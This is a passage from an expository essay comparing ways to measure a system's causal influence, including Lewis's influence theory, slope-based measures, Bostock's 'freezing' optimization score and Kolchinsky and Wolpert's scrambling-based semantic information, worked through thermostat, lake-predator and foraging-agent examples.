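Small alterations can also miss a cause. Lewis discusses Harry Frankfurt's example of a neuroscientist who wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, sees that he will do so anyway, and does nothing. If she had read anything else, she would have taken control of his brain and produced the same behaviour. However we alter Jones's initial brain state, he behaves the same, so that state has no influence on his behaviour, although it clearly caused it. Lewis answers by tracing influence step by step. The initial state influences Jones's brain and the neuroscientist's decision a moment later, and these influence his behaviour. Lewis counts anything at the start of such a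 chain as a cause. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, argues that cases in this style still defeat the theory. Even if Lewis is right, an observer who measured influence by comparing only Jones's initial brain state with his behaviour would find no effect.

Lewis also allows for patterns in which close alterations of the cause all lead to the same result and only distant ones make a difference. The household robot could easily fit this pattern. If it needs 40 minutes to tidy the room and its battery lasts an hour, shortening its run by five minutes has no effect, while removing it leaves the room untidy on half of evenings. Lewis avoids this difficulty by also counting more distant alterations, even complete removal. But he gives no rule for how distant an alteration may be, so whether the robot has any influence depends on which alterations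 we include.

### What a slope answers

A slope measures the effect of having slightly more or less of something, starting from the present state. For many decisions, this is the effect that matters. A lake manager choosing between a stock of 0.30 and 0.29 needs to know that N2 will fall by 0.03, not what the lake would be like without predators. We can even estimate such an effect for humanity if we specify the direction of the change. One percent fewer people and 1% lower emissions per person would have different effects, but we could estimate each from conditions close to today's.

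A local measure doesn't capture how much of the present state is due to the system. No small change around P = 0.3 affects whether N2 survives, so by this measure the predator has no influence on the species' survival. Yet N2 would die out without the predator. If we prefer a lake with both species, Yudkowsky's formula gives the predator infinitely many bits, because in this model the default probability of N2 surviving is zero.

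In principle we could recover the effect of removal by adding up slopes. The slope for N2 is 3 from P = 0.3 down to about 0.17 and zero below that, so the total loss is 0.4, which matches the table. But measuring the slope at every level would require emptying the lake of predators. N2 would be extinct by then, and restocking the predators wouldn't bring it back.

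## Freezing or scrambling a system's responses

The lake manager changed the number of predators. Another approach is to keep the whole system in place but stop it from responding to its surroundings. If a thermostat jams, the heater keeps giving off heat but no longer reacts to changes in the weather. Comparing the jammed heater with a working one shows the effect of those reactions without requiring anyone to describe a house with no heater.

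### Holding a heater at its present setting

In blog posts from 2022 and 2023, J Bostock turned this idea into a measure of how hard one part of a causal network is optimizing a variable. Somebody first chooses an earlier variable p, a later variable f, and the part of the network under study, A. The measure compares two slopes. One is the change in f per unit of a tiny change in p while A responds as usual. The other is the same slope when A stays at the value it actually had. Then

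Op(A; p, f) = −log₂ (slope with A free ÷ slope with A frozen)

If A cancels half of every disturbance, the score is 1 bit. If A does not respond to p, the two slopes are equal and the score is 0, so Bostock concludes that a system can optimize only if it gets information about p. The score can also be negative. A heater wired backwards, which adds half a degree for every degree the room is too warm, doubles every disturbance and scores −1 bit.

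Suppose that the weather, a heater, and a resident who opens and closes the windows all affect a room. We measure temperatures from the level at which everyone is comfortable. Let p be how far the weather would move the room from that level if nothing reacted, and let h and w be the degrees added by the heater and the windows. With invented numbers,

- f = p + h + w
- h = −4f
- w = −4f

For every degree that the room is too cold, the heater and the resident each add 4 degrees. Solving the equations gives f = p/9. A cold spell that would have cooled the room by 9 degrees cools it by only 1, because the heater and the windows each add 4.

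If we freeze the heater at +4 and the weather gets slightly colder, only the resident reacts, and the slope is 1/5 instead of 1/9. The heater therefore scores log₂(9/5), or about 0.85 bits.

| What we freeze | Change in the room per degree of weather | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The heater | 1/5 | 0.85 bits |
| The windows | 1/5 | 0.85 bits |
| Both | 1 | 3.17 bits |

The two separate scores add up to 1.70 bits, a little over half of the 3.17 bits that the heater and the resident achieve together. When we freeze one, the room drifts further from the comfortable level, so the other works harder and makes up for most of the loss. If we freeze them one after the other, the scores do add up to 3.17, with 0.85 bits for the first and 2.32 for the second. But the second always gets the larger share, although the equations treat the heater and the resident exactly alike.

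Freezing needs no null action, meaning a behaviour that counts as the system doing nothing. "Off" is an obvious candidate for a heater, but it is hard to say what a species or an industry does when it does nothing. Freezing instead uses the setting the system actually had. The measure also avoids distant counterfactual worlds, because both slopes concern tiny changes in p, after which the frozen setting is almost the one the heater would have had anyway. In Bostock's example, the score at 310 kelvin does not depend on what the system would do at 315. The measure also requires no default distribution or ranking of outcomes.

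### The same room over time

Bostock defines the measure on causal networks without loops, but the room has a loop because the heater and the temperature affect each other. We can remove the loop by giving each variable a separate copy for each moment, so that the temperature at one moment affects the heater at the next. Freezing the heater then means fixing its setting at each moment.

Suppose that at each step the heater and the resident each move a tenth of the way from their present setting to the one that the equations call for. The weather changes slightly and stays changed. Here is what happens afterwards:

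| Steps since the change | Slope, both free | Slope, heater frozen | Heater's score | Heater's and windows' scores added | Score for freezing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 1.58 | 3.17 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.400 | 1.74 | 3.47 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.300 | 1.42 | 2.84 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 0.111 | 0.225 | 1.02 | 2.04 | 3.17 |
| Many | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 3.17 |

The separate scores add up to more than the joint score at first, and to less later. After one step, the resident has not had time to make up for the frozen heater. Each of them has cancelled 0.4 of the disturbance, and whichever we count last appears to cut what remains from 0.6 to 0.2, a factor of three. In the long run, the resident makes up for much of the heater's absence. A score therefore means little unless we know the waiting time, as Yodzis found for the effects of changing a species' numbers.

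Bostock suggests applying the measure directly to the activations of an artificial neural network, which already form the kind of network Bostock requires. That seems a good place to start, since Jørgensen and colleagues exempted neural networks from their doubts about what counts as an intervention.

### Where the slopes mislead

The formula fails in several ordinary cases. A heater that kept the room at exactly the right temperature would have a slope of 0 and an infinite score. One that overcorrected would have a negative slope, which has no logarithm, so we would have to ignore the sign. The wire of an electric doorbell is the only route from the button to the bell, so freezing it makes the other slope in the ratio 0. The wire then scores minus infinity as a stabilizer of the bell, which is an odd description of a wire that is working normally. If both slopes are 0, the score is undefined.

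On-off controllers are a more practical problem, because many thermostats switch the heater on below one temperature and off above another. In a model that checks the room once a minute, a small enough change in the weather will usually not flip any of these decisions. Freezing the heater's responses then makes no difference, so it scores 0 bits even if it keeps the room within a degree of the target all winter. The heater would score well if we used a change of one degree instead, but the result would depend on the size of the change, and we would no longer be looking only at worlds very close to the actual one.

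The choice of A matters too. The heater works through a sensor, a wire and a burner in sequence. Freezing any one of them freezes the heat, so each scores 0.85 bits, and so do all three together, as happened with the car and its wheels. We therefore cannot use the score to identify which of the three is the optimizer, and flipping cells one at a time would not identify it either.

A local measure also doesn't capture what would happen in very different conditions. Suppose the heater works alone, with a slope of 1/5 and a score of 2.32 bits, and can add at most 8 degrees. It reaches this limit when the weather cools the room by 10 degrees. In colder weather, it cannot add more heat, so its score is 0. On a mild day, though, it has the same score as a heater that could add 80 degrees. Bostock adds up the effect along a path from one state of the world to another. The total is the optimizer's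 power, or how much variation it removes. If the weather's effect goes from 0 to −30 degrees, the small heater removes 8 degrees of variation and the large one removes 24. This distinguishes the two heaters, but we have to know how they behave in weather far from today's.

Bostock also suggests that worlds in which a system scores highly tend to be good for that system, and that AI designers might use this to encode what is good for people. The small heater fits this idea, since it loses control just as the room becomes very cold. But in the first room, the heater scores 0.85 bits whether the room is comfortable or 10 degrees too cold, because it can cancel the next small disturbance in both cases, even though it is worse off in the cold.

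For measuring influence, the most serious gap is that the measure gives 0 to anything that has an effect without reacting. Thick walls might halve the effect of the weather on a room, but they score 0 because they do not change with the weather, so freezing them makes no difference. Greenhouse gases from human activity made 2025 about 1.63 °C warmer, but if people would have emitted the same amounts after a slightly larger volcanic eruption, humanity scores 0 bits for optimizing the Earth's temperature. That seems right for steering, because people were not holding the temperature at any particular level, but it would be badly wrong as a measure of how much they changed it.

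### Pairing systems with the wrong surroundings

Scrambling keeps a system active but breaks the match between its state and the state of its surroundings. A bird that hid food in one forest can still fly and search after being moved to another, but its memory of the hiding places is useless there. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use scrambling to define semantic information, which is the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing.

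Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the world into a system X and an environment Y, choose a length of time, and state how likely each combination of starting states is.
2. Choose a viability function, which measures how well the system is persisting at the end of that time.
3. Scramble the starting states. Each state of the system and each state of the environment stays as common as before, but the pairing between them is now random. In symbols, p(x, y) becomes p(x) × p(y).
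4. Run the actual and the scrambled versions forward by the same rules. The difference in viability is the viability value of the information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy as the viability function. Entropy measures how widely the system's probability spreads over its possible states. Only a tiny share of those states are living ones, so a system with high entropy is almost certainly dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms outnumber the living arrangements by a factor of about 2^46,000,000.

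In their examples, if we scramble rocks by swapping them between fields, the rocks will be in much the same condition a year later, so a rock's information has almost no viability value. A hurricane needs a warm ocean, but it will be just as strong an hour after we move it to a different patch of warm ocean under cool air. If we move the bird in the same way, it is much more likely to die within a year.

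A full scramble shows how much a system's viability depends on its information, but not which part of the information matters. Suppose food is in one of two places, and an animal knows which, but also knows 1,000 bits of useless detail about its surroundings. A full scramble destroys all 1,001 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also consider partial scrambles, which merge some states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell them apart. They look for the partial scramble that destroys the most information without changing the viability. The amount of information that survives is the semantic information, which is 1 bit for this animal. Dividing it by the 1,001 bits gives the semantic efficiency, about 0.1%.

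### An agent that looks for food

The definitions were tested on a simulated agent in a row of five places, with food equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and walks towards it. It eats as soon as it is within one place of the food, and dies if it has not eaten after five steps. Death adds 100 bits of entropy, because a dead agent can be in many more states than a living one.

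An agent that knows which of five equally likely places holds the food has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. But if the food is in one of the three middle places, the agent can eat at once without knowing which one. The best partial scramble merges these three places and leaves 1.37 bits, so the semantic efficiency is about 0.6.

The viability value is 22.1 bits, mainly because scrambling makes the agent more likely to starve. After a full scramble, the agent walks towards a random place. It starves if the food is at one end of the row (2 chances in 5) and it doesn't walk that way (3 chances in 5), which happens 24% of the time. These deaths add about 24 bits of entropy, and smaller differences among the other states bring the figure down to 22.1. Kolchinsky and Wolpert divide the value by the 2.32 bits of information to get a thermodynamic multiplier of 9.5. The division makes sense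 because acquiring a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which could instead have lowered the agent's entropy by a bit directly.

In a second version, the agent walks away from where it believes the food is. It still has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the viability value is −13.7 bits. Its beliefs are accurate, so whenever the food is at one end of the row, it goes to the other end and starves. After a scramble, it sometimes walks toward the food by mistake and finds it. The amount of semantic information is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is doing well, and anyone reporting it should also report the viability value.

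We can also use a scramble for other outcomes, such as whether the robot keeps a room tidy. If we swap floor plans between houses, every house still has a working robot, but with the wrong map. If a room is then tidy on one evening in four instead of every evening, the robot's knowledge of the house contributes 2 bits to tidiness. We don't have to decide whether the robot broke down or never existed, but the 2 bits leave out whatever it achieves without a map.

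### Information that arrives along the way

The bird's memory is stored semantic information because the bird has it at the start. A bacterium that swims towards food gets its information as it goes, and for such cases Kolchinsky and Wolpert define observed semantic information. The scramble keeps the actual pairing of the system's and environment's starting states, but at every later step it makes the system's next state depend less on the environment, or not at all. The environment still responds to the system as before. This is close to Bostock's freezing, except that the system keeps changing according to its own state instead of repeating what it actually did.

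Both kinds depend on where we draw the system's boundary, how long we wait and which starting states we allow. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing all three to maximize the semantic information, which might pick out agents automatically. This would answer Demski's request for an agency detector, but they leave it to future work, and it is unclear which of their measures we should maximize. The food-avoiding agent has as much semantic information as the food-seeking one, so maximizing it would not distinguish a competent agent from a self-destructive one.

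Researchers must also choose a viability function. If viability is measured by low entropy, a person who turned into a rhinoceros would count as having persisted, because humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses an alternative that Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention, the probability that the system is still in a chosen set of acceptable states.

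### Foragers and daisies

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to an animal foraging on a flat plain. The forager burns fuel as it moves in a straight line, turning towards food it detects within a distance R. It can collect only food that comes within a smaller distance r. The viability function is the forager's expected lifetime. They made the forager's sense of direction less accurate, rather than swapping foragers between plains, and simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

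Up to a certain level, the noise made almost no difference. Beyond it, lifetimes fell sharply. They call the information at this point the semantic threshold, and derived it from the geometry alone:

threshold = log₂ (π ÷ arcsin(r/R))

If a forager can detect food at twice the distance from which it can collect it, r/R is 1/2 and the threshold is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The forager has to get the direction right to within 30 degrees on either side, or it will sometimes walk past its food. More accuracy than that only makes the walk slightly shorter. The threshold does not depend on how fast the forager moves or burns fuel, and it was the same for four styles of searching.

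This result is clear, but Sowinski and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which the forager has almost no effect on the food supply. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) studies a case in which living things and their environment influence each other. Daisy World is a simple model of a planet whose plants help keep its temperature steady as its star grows brighter. In the new version, the star's brightness also fluctuates at random by a few percent. This model has a semantic threshold too, which is the total amount of information the plants and the planet must share for the plants to survive.

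Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, review this work and report similar thresholds in networks of coupled oscillators, where the thresholds depend on which oscillators are connected. They say the viability function emerges from the system's own dynamics and is not imposed from outside. Sowinski and colleagues make a similar claim. But according to the 2018 paper, the scientist analysing the system determines it, and Kolchinsky is a co-author of all three. The 2018 account seems more accurate, since one group chose entropy and another chose lifetime. The choice may not always matter much, since in the foraging model any percentile of the lifetimes gives the same threshold as the average.

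LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, separate information from usefulness more sharply. They construct controllers that pass on identical amounts of information but have opposite results, as a thermostat and the same thermostat with its output reversed would. They also prove that if challenges are unpredictable and need different responses, and the controller is the only route from challenge to output, a controller that succeeds must be receiving information about the challenges. This agrees with Bostock's point that a part which ignores p scores 0.

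### What each method holds fixed

| | Freezing | Scrambling the start | Scrambling each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Exactly what it did in the actual history | Responds by its usual rules, from a mismatched start | Changes by its own state, ignoring some or all of its surroundings |
| What stays the same | Everything that does not depend on p | How common each starting state is, and all the rules | The starting pairs, and how the environment responds |
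| What we measure | How much a small disturbance changes f | How well the system persists | How well the system persists |

Suppose the weather's effect on the room varies from day to day in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9 degrees. With the heater and the resident both responding, the standard deviation of the room's temperature is 1 degree. If we freeze the heater at its average setting, the standard deviation rises to 1.8 degrees. The entropy of a bell curve grows with the logarithm of its width, so freezing adds log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, of entropy, which matches Bostock's score. If we scramble the heater's responses by giving it each day its setting from another day, chosen at random, the standard deviation is about 1.97 degrees and the entropy rises by 0.98 bits. Scrambling adds more entropy because a heater with the wrong day's setting sometimes heats the room during a warm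 spell.

Freezing and scrambling also treat chance differently. LuValle and colleagues consider a case where a fair coin toss determines whether a signal is reversed. If we keep the same toss and change the signal, the output always changes. If we average over tosses, the output carries no information about the signal. Freezing measures influence in one actual history, with its chance events held fixed, while scrambling uses probabilities across many histories. A system whose effect depends on chance can therefore have a large effect when measured by freezing and none when measured by scrambling.

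An experimenter can also freeze the surroundings instead of the system. LuValle and colleagues do this in a row of simulated cells, each on or off. They change one cell in a chosen region and, at every step, reset everything outside the region to its undisturbed state. Any change that persists must then have survived inside the region. This separates a region's memory from effects that leave it and come back, which neither of the other methods does. But a mechanism that repairs damage also erases the change, so a region may score low because it repairs itself well.

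Scrambling is hard to apply to large entangled systems because it needs many systems and many environments to mix. A researcher can find many birds and forests, but only one humanity and one Earth. Shuffling the simulated states of a model is possible, but many of the new pairs would make no sense, such as fishing fleets where there is no sea. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that if a system and its environment interact strongly, scrambling them can add or remove a great deal of energy, which their method does not account for.

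Freezing avoids these mismatches because what people actually did suits the world in which they did it. For example, we could compare how much a slightly warmer summer would reduce the harvest if farmers planted and watered exactly as they had with how much it would reduce the harvest if they adapted. Researchers could estimate both losses from past summers. The comparison would show how well farmers protect the harvest from a little extra heat, but not how large the harvest would be without farmers.
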